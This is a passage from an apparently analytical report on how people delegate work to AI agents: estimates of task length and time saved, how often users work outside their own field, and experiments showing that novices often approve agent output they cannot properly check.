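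The estimates of task length are less certain for the longest tasks. Johnston and colleagues tested their model on 1,000 competitive programming problems, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the fastest solvers' times. But these problems are short and self-contained, so they are a poor test of whether the model can recognise a day's work. The study also sampled only 0.1% of individual accounts that allow OpenAI to train on their data. And a request for eight hours of work doesn't mean the agent completed it.

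The largest requests in a conversation tended to come first. An opening message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People seem to hand over most of a task at once and then refine the result, so the agent does much of the work before they see any of it.

Anthropic estimated what the work in each Claude Code session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The mix of work changed over that time, but the average also rose within the main kinds of work, by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

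A freelance price reflects the cost of doing a task more than the value of the result. A complex dashboard might cost thousands to commission even if nobody uses it. The 27% figure is therefore further evidence that tasks have become longer or harder, but only weak evidence that they have become more useful.

### The estimate of 269 minutes against 36

Yang and colleagues estimate that an average task takes a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87%. Both figures rest largely on assumptions about people's time.

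The 269-minute estimate adds a fixed number of minutes for each action in the agent's records that a Search user would have to do by hand: 5 for running a command, 10 for editing a file, and 15 for writing a new one. Looking things up counts as zero, because Search already does that. The estimate assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent, but an experienced person might need only three commands to find a mistake that took the agent forty. A second estimate, made by a model that read only the request and judged how long the manual work would take, averaged 227 minutes.

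The 36-minute estimate adds an assumed ten minutes for the person's part to the 26 minutes that Computer worked on its own. It uses the same ten minutes for every task, so it can't show whether longer tasks take longer to check. It also counts a task as done when the agent finishes, whether or not the result is correct.

Yang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the ten minutes the person spends. The person could spend 24 times as long, or four hours, before Computer lost its time advantage, and 26 times as long before it lost its cost advantage. For consumer goods, where the advantage was smallest, the limits were 11 times for time and 12 times for cost. They also found that Computer would still save time if they had overstated the manual work sevenfold.

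This is reassuring about whether agents save time at all, but each test changed only one assumption. If the manual work takes a third as long as estimated, it takes about 90 minutes. Computer takes 26 minutes, so the person would have about 64 minutes for specifying and checking before delegating stopped saving time. Someone could reasonably spend an hour checking a forecast that will decide how a company spends its budget.

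A threefold error is also plausible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a model estimate how long 34 pieces of its staff's work would have taken without AI. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, and most were too long.

METR also used records to estimate how much time people spent working with the agent. Across 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven members of its technical staff, it counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. The seven people's time savings on the tasks they gave the agent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as an upper limit. On the same basis, the ten minutes that Yang and colleagues assumed would imply a saving of about 27 times, twice that of METR's most efficient user. The tasks and people differ, and METR's savings would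 be even smaller if it had counted long stretches of reading code without typing. The active users whom Yang and colleagues interviewed reported a median saving of about 25 times, but from memory.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would overstate the benefit if people would not otherwise have done the tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three measures, from smallest to largest: the speed-up on old tasks, the increase in value and the speed-up on new tasks. In the four-task example, the time needed for the two old tasks falls from 87 to 41, a speed-up of 2.1 times. The value of everything the person completes rises from 120 to 340, or 2.8 times. All four tasks would have taken 276 with the assistant and now take 87, a speed-up of 3.2 times. The 269 minutes that Yang and colleagues estimated belong to the last kind of comparison, because they are the time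 a person would need to reproduce what the agent did. Epoch AI notes of its own estimates for software engineers that people without AI would not reproduce the same output, but would build less or build something different.

Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks "Cadillac tasks" when the speed-up on new tasks far exceeds the gain in value, and METR found some among its own staff. Of eight pieces of work that one person reviewed, about three and a half would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time that the person's tasks would have taken without it. Such work can still be worth having, but people may check a nice-to-have tool less carefully than one they needed, even though it can do as much damage if it goes wrong.

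### New tasks or old tasks sent to a different tool

Another explanation for the gap in difficulty between Computer and Search follows from the break-even rule. If people send short tasks to the assistant and long ones to the agent, the agent's tasks will be harder even if nobody attempts anything new. If the marketing manager used to bring five easy and five hard questions a week to Search, and now takes the hard ones to Computer, a comparison of the two products would show a large difference in difficulty, although her work has not changed.

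Yang and colleagues recognise this problem, so they used nearly identical requests to compare how long the two products worked. Their figures on difficulty, however, come from requests drawn at random. Because both requests in each comparison came from the same person, the difference in difficulty can't be explained by more ambitious people using Computer, but it may still reflect the same person using each product for a different purpose.

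There is good reason to think that people are selective about which tasks they do with AI. METR (2026) ran into this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Agents make the most difference on tasks like these, and METR concluded that the experiment no longer gave a reliable estimate of the speed-up.

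Sorting also happens within a type of work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) points out that a saving measured on particular requests to Claude need not apply to the rest of the occupational task. A lawyer might delegate the comparison of two versions of a contract to an agent but negotiate the changes herself, and a study could classify both as contract work.

But sorting can't easily explain everything. People used Search more after they started using Computer, when their Search use should have fallen if Computer had only taken over the hard requests. Long requests to Codex also grew, which is a change within one product rather than a difference between an agent and an assistant. Some of that growth may still be work that people used to do by hand and only recently trusted an agent to do, especially as the models improved.

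Asking people what they would otherwise have done gives more direct evidence. In an internal Anthropic survey cited by METR, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. In an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees, Berkeley researchers Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye found that workers were "reviving long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both groups work at technology companies, and the first works for a company that sells an agent, so the share of such work may differ elsewhere.

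Both are probably happening, and sorting probably explains a good part of the gap between 50% and 26%. Researchers could separate the two effects with a record of everything the same people worked on before and after they got an agent, including what they did by hand, but the published comparisons don't include one.

The distinction matters for oversight because someone who delegates a task they used to do by hand already has some idea of what a good result looks like. With new tasks, this varies. METR's engineers could presumably have built their nice-to-have tools themselves if they had thought it worth the time, so they were reasonably well placed to judge them. The marketing manager was not well placed to judge the agent's work, even though it saved her time.

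## How often people use agents for work outside their field

The coffee company's marketing manager is an outsider to forecasting, meaning that the task belongs to another occupation. If most people who delegate to agents are outsiders too, many of them are probably supervising work they couldn't have done. AI companies have published figures on this ranging from 16.8% to 59%, but they measure different things, and none is exactly the share of delegated work that outsiders supervise.

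### Perplexity's eight occupation groups

Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 people from each of eight occupation groups, all of whom used both Perplexity's agent, Computer, and its assistant, Search. On average, 59% of requests to Computer fell outside the person's main field, compared with 50% of requests to Search. The gap varied a good deal between groups.

| Main field | Gap between Computer and Search (percentage points) | Where Computer requests outside the field mostly went |
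|---|---|---|
| Management and entrepreneurship | +19 | Digital technology (16%), public service (14%) |
| Digital technology | +13 | Financial services (12%), marketing (11%) |
| Arts and design | +12 | Digital technology (10%), education (10%) |
| Healthcare and human services | +10 | Public service (10%), digital technology (10%) |
| Education | +6 | Healthcare (12%) |
| Marketing and sales | +5 | Digital technology (14%) |
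| Public service and safety | +2 | Financial services (11%), education (9%) |
| Financial services | +1 | Digital technology (15%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all the group's requests to Computer. With Search, digital technology was the top outside destination for every other group, while Computer requests were more spread out. Yang and colleagues infer that people use Search to look up technical facts close to their own work, and Computer to delegate work that would normally need a specialist from another field. The destinations alone can't show this, because a request classed as finance could be for a holiday budget or a company valuation.

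### What the 59% measures

Yang and colleagues inferred people's occupations from their searches. They assigned each search to an occupation group by topic, so a search about programming counted as digital technology, and they treated each person's most common group as their occupation. A nurse who mostly searches for help with a programming hobby would therefore count as a technology worker, and using Computer to draw up her ward's rota would count as work outside her field.

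The method also makes searches look closer to a person's field than they are, because it defines the field as the most common subject of those same searches. Suppose somebody divides her work evenly between law and design in both products. If she makes ten searches, they usually won't split five and five, and the more common subject will account for 62% of them on average. Her requests to Computer will still divide evenly. She will therefore appear to leave her field in 38% of her searches and 50% of her agent requests, a gap of 12 points, even though she uses both products the same way. With 100 searches, the gap shrinks to four points.

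More searches would not help if a user prefers different products for different subjects. Yang and colleagues define her field by her searches, so if she did most of her legal research with Search and most of her design work with Computer, she would count as a lawyer who often asks an agent for designs. If they defined her field by her agent requests instead, she would count as a designer who often searches for law, and Search would have the higher share of work outside the field. They don't report this second comparison.

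The size of this bias depends on which searches were used to define each person's field. The paper describes them in one place as searches from before the person started using Computer, and in another as every search during the three-month study. Using the earlier searches would make the comparison fairer, because fewer of them would also count towards the result.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the two kinds of request differently, using a fixed rule based on topic for searches and a model that read each Computer request and chose a group. The marketing manager's request for a forecast might count as marketing under the rule, because it is about customers, but as digital technology according to the model, because it involves building something. If this happened often enough, it could account for the whole nine-point gap. Sorting the study's 10,000 pairs of nearly identical requests both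 ways would have been a good test of whether the methods agree, but the paper doesn't report one.

The large gap for management may have a similar cause. Managers and founders deal with money, staff and technology as part of their jobs, but a model that has to assign a manager's budget to a single group will probably choose finance.

Some of the requests may have nothing to do with work. Healthcare was the most common outside subject for people in education, probably because they were asking about their own health rather than doing nurses' work. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that Computer's users in its first three months were disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers, who may be more inclined to try an agent on unfamiliar work.

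Agents still plausibly take people further from their own fields than assistants do. But the nine-point gap is a poor measure of how much further, and the 59% is not a share of any one person's job.

### ChatGPT users who stated their occupation

The lowest published figure, 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work, has spread mostly through citations. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) describe this share as people "taking on work outside their own occupation". They cite OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which announces results from Chin and Richmond's *Work at the Frontier* (2026).

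Chin and Richmond identified people's occupations from the roles users had stated in their ChatGPT Business accounts. They sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight occupation groups, and used a model to match each message to an activity in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic tasks, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, 21.8% as tasks from the person's own occupation, and 16.8% as tasks from another occupation.

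Excluding the generic messages raises the share from other occupations to 43.5%. This figure is more comparable to Perplexity's because Yang and colleagues had no generic category. It is not far below their 50% for Search, and both figures describe an assistant. They also report 59% for an agent, but there is no comparable agent figure from people who stated their occupation.

"Taking on work" also overstates what Chin and Richmond's data show. They counted messages, so a salesperson who asks how to read a balance sheet may count the same as one who has ChatGPT prepare the accounts. They didn't observe whether anyone used the answers, whether a specialist reviewed them, or whether the person could have done the task without AI.

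The boundaries between occupations are also loose. Chin and Richmond assign discussing goods or services with customers to customer service and communicating with government agencies to law, and they list both among the tasks that often cross between occupations. But telling a customer about a product is also part of a marketer's job, so counting it as crossing makes crossing look more common. On the other hand, they left out messages that matched occupations beyond their eight, such as healthcare, which makes crossing look less common.

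Chin and Richmond took people's roles from their Business accounts but the messages from their individual accounts. People may be more likely to use an individual account for a side business or for something their colleagues don't need to see, so the mix of tasks in these messages may differ from the mix at work.

Marketing tasks made up an average of 8.9% of the messages from people in other occupations, and engineering tasks made up 7.4%. Design tasks made up only 1.7%, even though designers drew on other fields more than any other group did. The most common marketing task among people outside marketing was developing promotional material such as adverts and flyers. Calculating financial data was common in every occupation outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications was common in every occupation outside engineering.

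### Records from Claude Code, Codex and Cowork

People who use the programming agent Claude Code but don't have a software job have probably done at least some work from another occupation. Anthropic had a model infer each user's occupation from the project's background information, file names, documents and vocabulary, and told it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts therefore counts as a lawyer. This method is more careful than going by the most common topic, but a programmer who builds the same script for a law firm could be misclassified as a lawyer.

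The model found enough evidence to name an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and mathematical jobs were the largest group, followed in order by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and science. Outside software, use grew fastest in management, sales and legal jobs. These rankings show that people from many occupations use a programming agent, but not how much of their work they use it for. They may also overstate the number of users from outside software, because the model labelled someone as a programmer only when it found clear evidence of a software job, which many programmers may not have given.

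OpenAI's figures for Codex are more dramatic. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual accounts, 189-fold among organisations and 12-fold among OpenAI's own staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that every number comes from the company that sells the product. A more basic problem is that "non-developer" doesn't refer to a person's job.

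Johnston and colleagues, whose research OpenAI was summarising, labelled people by their most common type of request in the 30 days to 11 June. A lawyer who mostly asks Codex for programs counts as a developer, and a programmer who mostly asks for help with a hobby counts as a non-developer. The group whose growth is supposed to show people moving into programming therefore excludes those who have moved furthest. In a small check on OpenAI staff, the labels matched job titles for over 90% of engineers and sales employees, but those two groups are probably among the easiest to tell apart.

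The timing of the labels may also exaggerate the growth. People who tried Codex in 2025 and then stopped using it would have made no requests in those 30 days, so they presumably have no label, and leaving them out would make the starting group smaller.

More than a quarter of the output tokens Codex produced for OpenAI's business staff were for engineering or coding. This result comes closer to measuring how often people use agents for work outside their field. Code can take up a lot of text, so engineering and coding may make up a smaller share of the staff's tasks. The figure may also not be typical, because few business departments have so many engineers nearby.

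According to OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), knowledge workers whose main work is not software development make up about 20% of Codex users, and 46% of them use it to write code in a given week. The 46% includes anyone who used it for even one short script that week, and the group includes researchers, many of whom have always written code.

Other records suggest that much of what people delegate isn't specialist work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes 1.2 million sessions with its office-work agent from May 2026. Business processes and operations, such as combining scattered updates into a report or building a checklist for new staff, accounted for 33.4% of sessions, and drafting and other content creation for another 16.4%. Anthropic calls these two categories, about half of all sessions, "the work around the work" because the tasks are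 part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility.

The true share of routine work could be lower than half. Anthropic classified sessions by the work done, without knowing the person's job. It had no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources, so it counted much of that work as business processes. Reconciling two spreadsheets, for example, may be a chore for a project manager but is core work for an accountant.

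### Chores, neighbouring skills and distant specialisms

For oversight, how much a person knows about a task matters more than whether the task falls outside their occupation. The published categories mix together three cases that are worth separating.

Routine chores are the least worrying. A team leader who has an agent combine six status updates into one report could have done it herself. She may miss an omission if she reads the report in a hurry, but she knows enough about what her team did that month to find it. The Cowork sessions, and the fact that most ChatGPT messages are generic, suggest that chores make up much of what people use AI for.

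A neighbouring skill is one that a person needs for their own subject but hasn't learned. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts. The accountant also notices when the script mishandles an unusual month-end case. Anthropic rates the accountant as an expert at the task even though the code is unfamiliar. OpenAI describes a mathematics professor, Taiyo Inoue, who has Codex write scripts to update his course website. He can check that the right assignment appears on the right date without reading the script.

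This works as long as faults show up in the part of the work the person understands. The leakage in the coffee forecast didn't show up there, because the list of names looked reasonable to someone who knew only the customers.

A distant specialist's work is further from what the person knows, because neither the subject nor the method is familiar. Among the Computer users Yang and colleagues interviewed, some prepared legal work without legal training, some built software without a technical background, and some combined accounting, law and compliance in a single piece of work. These are the clearest cases of people supervising work they couldn't have done themselves, but the interviews can't show how common such cases are.

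It is hard to tell from usage logs how often people use agents for work outside their field. A request labelled "legal" might come from someone who is relying on the agent in place of a lawyer and intends to sign whatever it drafts, or from someone who only wants a lease summarised before sending it to her solicitor.

Hiring offers some indirect evidence, since people who can get specialist work from AI should have less reason to hire a specialist. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT conversations with job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations and about 1.3% of the postings, and postings for it had fallen more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation made up about 1% of the conversations and 10% of the postings. Clients seem to write more of their own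 text but still pay other people to produce videos.

Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit the pattern of gaining share on Upwork if ChatGPT use was relatively low or losing share if it was high, but the other 20 did not. Corporate and contract law gained about half a percentage point of all postings between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so clients there show no sign of abandoning lawyers. Over the same period, web development lost about two points while mobile development gained more than two.

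Chin and colleagues don't claim that these comparisons prove substitution, because the two sets of records come from different people. ChatGPT is also an assistant rather than an agent, and agents may change what clients are willing to attempt alone. So far, the evidence is consistent with people commonly using AI for chores and skills close to their own, while still often paying specialists for work in more distant fields.

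A 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, also counts against a rapid change in what people do at work. Workers given an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, but there was little evidence that the tool changed how many tasks they did or which ones. The tool was an assistant built into familiar office software, so the experiment is better evidence about chores than about what people do with a more capable agent.

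### Why people take on the work

Companies most often say that people use agents for work outside their field because they don't want to wait. OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study describes a marketer who can fix a website "without waiting for a developer", and its account of Codex describes a product manager who builds a dashboard instead of asking another team for it. These are the company's own examples, but they match a familiar problem in large organisations, where a specialist may take two weeks to start a job that takes an hour.

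Cost is another likely reason. The people Yang and colleagues interviewed reported the largest savings on work that would otherwise have needed outside specialists or suppliers, for which they estimated the agent was 120 to 750 times cheaper. They made these estimates from memory, and the comparison is fair only if the agent's work was as good as the specialist's.

Chin and Richmond found that, among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9% of messages in workspaces with two to five accounts concerned another occupation's tasks, compared with 16.3% in workspaces with more than 100. The difference is modest, and they found no steady trend among the heaviest users. They suggest that people in small organisations use AI for help that a colleague would provide in a larger one.

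The idea of crossing occupations also makes least sense in a small firm. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) reports that the researchers say they can't distinguish new work from responsibilities people already had. The owner of a two-person business was probably reviewing contracts and writing adverts long before ChatGPT. AI may have made the owner better at these tasks without moving them into a new field.

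People also use agents for work that is too small or unusual for anyone to commission. OpenAI reports that Luke Xing, who has hearing loss in one ear, used Codex to build an app that adjusts the sound on his devices because no commercial product did what he needed. Several of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed used Computer for jobs they had been neglecting, such as chasing unpaid invoices. Workers at the technology company the Berkeley researchers followed similarly revived tasks they had long deferred.

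These reasons affect whether anyone can check the result. Someone who uses an agent to avoid a two-week queue works near a specialist, who could perhaps look over the result in ten minutes even if building it would have taken a day. If there is no specialist, or the specialist costs too much, the person usually has nobody to show it to.

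## How well outsiders do with AI help

The initial quality of an outsider's work matters a lot when there is no specialist to review it. In two 2024 experiments, researchers gave office workers an AI assistant for tasks from another occupation and compared the results with specialists' work. The evidence on agents is newer and comes mainly from Anthropic's records of Claude Code and a study that followed 20 professionals through a single task.

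### Consultants doing data science

BCG first tested AI on the kind of work its consultants already did. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that in this trial of 758 knowledge workers, AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. BCG later wrote that when the AI wasn't good enough at a task, people relied on it too much and did worse than they would have done alone.

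*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a spring 2024 experiment that tested BCG consultants on data-science work they don't normally do. The researchers randomly assigned consultants either to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, or to work without AI. Consultants had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three that the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. To set a standard, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. A total of 487 consultants finished both tasks.

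| Task | Points below the standard without ChatGPT | Points below the standard with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: clean and merge two sets of sales data | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics: find faults in an AI's analysis and interpret results | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction: build a model of football results for investors | 43 | 26 |

ChatGPT helped on all three tasks, most of all in coding. According to BCG, even consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' standard with it, compared with 29% for those without it. However, the coding score counts how many of ten steps a person got right. The steps were meant to find a company's five most valuable customers, and someone who gets eight steps right may still name the wrong customers. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted this task with ChatGPT got everything right, and nobody did without it.

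BCG plausibly attributes the large gain in coding to consultants' experience of cleaning data with other software. They knew what a correct result should look like even though they couldn't write the code. Prediction was further from their usual work, and ChatGPT often misunderstood the goal when people pasted in the whole task at once. BCG reports that people with ChatGPT were more likely to go wrong on the prediction task than people without it, although they scored higher on average.

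With ChatGPT, consultants who were already comfortable with coding came within five points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, but fell 20 points short on prediction. The statistics task involved no coding, so BCG suspects their advantage came from a programmer's habit of breaking a problem into parts and checking each one.

After the tasks, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better than the others at answering technical questions without it, and they were worse at judging its limits. Wiles and colleagues showed everyone four problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve, and those who had just used it rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. They apparently expected too much of it because they had just spent an afternoon using it successfully on work outside their field.

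The comparison with data scientists favors the consultants, because the data scientists worked without AI. A company choosing between the two today would presumably give AI to both. BCG employed most of the researchers and advises companies on AI, so it had some interest in a positive result.

### Writers, marketers and developers at IG

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, made the fairer comparison by giving AI to some of the specialists too. Their experiment involved 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading company. The specialists were web analysts, who regularly write investing articles for the company's website. A second group, marketing specialists from the same department, knew roughly what the analysts did but had never written such articles. The third group, data scientists and software developers, had no background in marketing or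 writing.

Everyone outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group access to AI tools that IG had built for its own staff. *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) report the average grades on a scale from 1 to 5.

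| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Data scientists and developers | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders wrote outlines about as good as the writers' and better than what the writers produced without it. Only the marketing specialists also matched the writers on the articles themselves. The technologists scored about half a point lower, and AI may not have improved their articles. Rand gives their grade with AI as 3.42, while Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without. The difference is too small to matter, so the main benefit was speed. Across all the groups, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without.

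Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the pattern to "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's expertise is from what the task requires. An outline follows a template, and a newcomer can tell whether a suggested topic is sensible, but an article requires many small judgements about tone, emphasis and audience. "GenAI wall" is the researchers' term for the point where AI stops closing the gap.

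Interviews with the participants suggest what went wrong. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that the technologists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documentation. They removed the "marketing spin", cut articles below the length that works well in search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist didn't understand the AI's suggested opening lines and "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. But marketing specialists could tell which parts of a draft were worth keeping.

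Harvard Business Review adds that many technologists copied and pasted what the AI gave them. Some may have edited the drafts while others pasted them, but the two habits have different implications for agents. If editing made the articles worse, the technologists should have left the drafts alone, and an agent that delivers a finished article might narrow the gap. If the pasted text was the weaker part, the AI's writing needed corrections that the technologists couldn't make, and an agent would only give them the same weak article sooner. Grading the AI's drafts before anyone edited them would help decide between these explanations.

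Without AI, the marketing specialists' outlines were no better than the developers', even though the marketers worked alongside the writers. Their knowledge seems to have helped only once they had a draft to react to. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers "knew what good content looked like" but had no practice producing it. This is encouraging for supervision because it suggests people can judge and improve work they couldn't have written from scratch, if they know the field well enough to recognise good work.

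The experiment was small and covered one company and one kind of article. If half of the 12 web analysts used AI, each of their averages rests on six people, so the lack of a clear difference between them and the marketers is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good. The tools were assistants from 2024, and people saw the outline before they wrote the article. Someone using an agent might ask for the article directly and never see the outline, which is the part they could judge. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves.

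### Expertise and job title in Claude Code

Anthropic's records cover far more people than either experiment, and all of those people used an agent. A model read the transcript of each session and judged whether the user had achieved their goal, but nobody graded the results themselves. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged it successful and found at least one solid piece of evidence, such as passing tests, finished code saved to the project's records or the user's explicit confirmation.

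Verified success was about twice as common for people who knew the subject. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. These rates adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job. They look low partly because many sessions leave no solid evidence either way. When Anthropic counted every session judged at least a partial success, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for people rated intermediate or higher. On both measures, the gap between novices and intermediates was larger than the gap between intermediates and experts.

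Anthropic found that novices also recovered less often when a session ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, meaning that the session failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Verified success in troubled sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. The experts were probably stuck on harder problems, too, since the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top.

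Job titles made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

Both results can hold because Anthropic rates a person's expertise at the task rather than in their profession. A senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a novice, while the accountant counts as an expert at her reconciliation script even though she has never used Python. Success seems to depend on understanding the problem, and people in most occupations have plenty of problems they understand.

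The way Anthropic identified occupations probably strengthens this pattern. The model identified lawyers by signs such as contracts and legal vocabulary, so the lawyers it found were mostly working on legal problems. A lawyer building a booking system for her sister's restaurant would leave few signs of her profession, so the model might not assign her an occupation. The narrow gap between occupations is therefore good evidence that people can manage programming for problems in their own field, but it offers little evidence of how they do when the subject is also unfamiliar.

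The gap could also be narrow even if one group lacks the knowledge it needs far more often than the other. Suppose that novices reach verified success in 15% of sessions and everyone else in 31%, whatever their job. If novices account for 5% of software workers' sessions and 30% of other people's, the two groups will succeed 30% and 26% of the time. Those are the rates Anthropic found across all sessions, including those without code. The shares of novices are invented, but they show that a four-point gap is compatible with a sixfold difference in those shares.

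### Success as the user sees it

Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, so a user who asks Claude to run the tests may get a higher expertise rating for asking and a verified success when the tests pass. The looser measure of success doesn't require such evidence and still shows a gap, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole link. But both ratings come from the same transcript, so a session that goes badly may also make its user look less expert.

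The user's confirmation is a weaker sign of success than passing tests. If the coffee company's marketing manager had told the agent that the forecast was exactly what she wanted, her session could have counted as a verified success. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem when it suggests that managers may score well because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. But tests are evidence only of what they check, and code can run perfectly and still produce a worthless forecast.

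The true gap between novices and experts could be wider or narrower than the records suggest. Novices who can't see a fault will sometimes confirm faulty work, which makes them look more successful than they are. They may also fail to run tests or save their code properly, so some of their good work will leave no evidence. Settling this would take people who can judge the finished work, as in the experiments at BCG and IG.

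### Twenty professionals and one agent

Ma and colleagues observed 20 employees of a large technology company as they worked with AI, and had people grade the results. Five participants each came from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each person had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, who normally got several days and no AI.

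The task had a trap much like the one in the coffee forecast. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to build a substitute. Ma and colleagues had checked beforehand that an agent given only the instructions would build it from the same columns it then used to predict who left. For example, the agent might label everybody who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, and then "predict" leavers from their hours and meetings. The model would appear at least 90% accurate, but it would only have recovered the agent's own rule.

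Two researchers with data-science expertise checked and corrected an AI's preliminary grades. They scored each piece of work for completeness (whether it contained the four required parts) and validity (whether it handled the missing data properly and avoided common mistakes). They also scored participants' understanding, using questions about what each person's own model did. Ma and colleagues separated experts from novices by self-reported data-science experience and confidence. The eight experts included all five data scientists, but also two product managers and a software engineer.

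| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Models with the circular fault | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The novices' work was on average about 15 percentage points more complete. Two designers handed in everything required but scored zero on understanding. One of them had sent the agent only two messages, first giving it the whole task and then asking whether the result met all the requirements.

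Experts understood their work better than novices did, but their work wasn't much more valid. None of the 11 people whose models had the circular fault noticed it, and those 11 included four experts, who were most of the experts in the study. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they knew about the problem, so expertise evidently gave people a chance of seeing it. Two novices also ended up with models without the fault, although neither seems to have known why that mattered.

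Ma and colleagues summarise the difference in working style as "experts decide, novices approve". Their records of what people did support the claim about novices better than the claim about experts. Ten of the 12 novices left the implementation to the agent, one steered it, and one refused to build anything. But three of the eight experts also left the implementation to the agent and then only skimmed the result. The other five steered the agent's method, and four of them also gave it substantial criticism when they reviewed its work.

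The word "approve" is also a little unfair to the novices, because five of them asked the agent questions when they reviewed the work. One designer spent most of the session trying to understand the statistics, but half an hour of questions didn't teach him enough to make the decisions. He finished with almost nothing built and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

Results depended on how closely people worked with the agent as well as how much they knew. Participants who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood their work much better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). One experienced data scientist handed everything to a group of agents, ran out of time to review the result, and understood very little of it. Another understood his work completely but finished only an eighth of it. The half-hour limit makes this trade-off look more severe than it would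 be in many jobs. With a few more hours, the careful experts might have finished valid models, though the novices might also have used the time to learn.

Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Before the session, seven of the 12 described a way of working with more human control than they then used, and none described less. Experts were about right on average. Some participants said they normally work differently on familiar tasks, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, an employer who asks staff how closely they supervise agents may get the most misleading answers from the people who know least about the work.

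Trust in AI was related to how people felt about the work, but had little relation to its quality. Those who had been more comfortable delegating were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with it, although the graders found it no better. This is a problem for any measure that relies on users to confirm success, since a trusting user may confirm bad work as readily as good work. By contrast, a designer with little trust in AI felt uncomfortable asking for something she didn't know how to do, but saw no alternative. She had the lowest possible confidence in the result, which was 63% complete.

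The study can't clearly separate the effects of trust and expertise, because people with more expertise also tended to trust AI more. Only one of the eight experts distrusted it, so the study reveals little about whether sceptical experts work differently from trusting ones. Twenty people from a single company are also too few to establish the size of these differences, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

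### Large gains and uneven results

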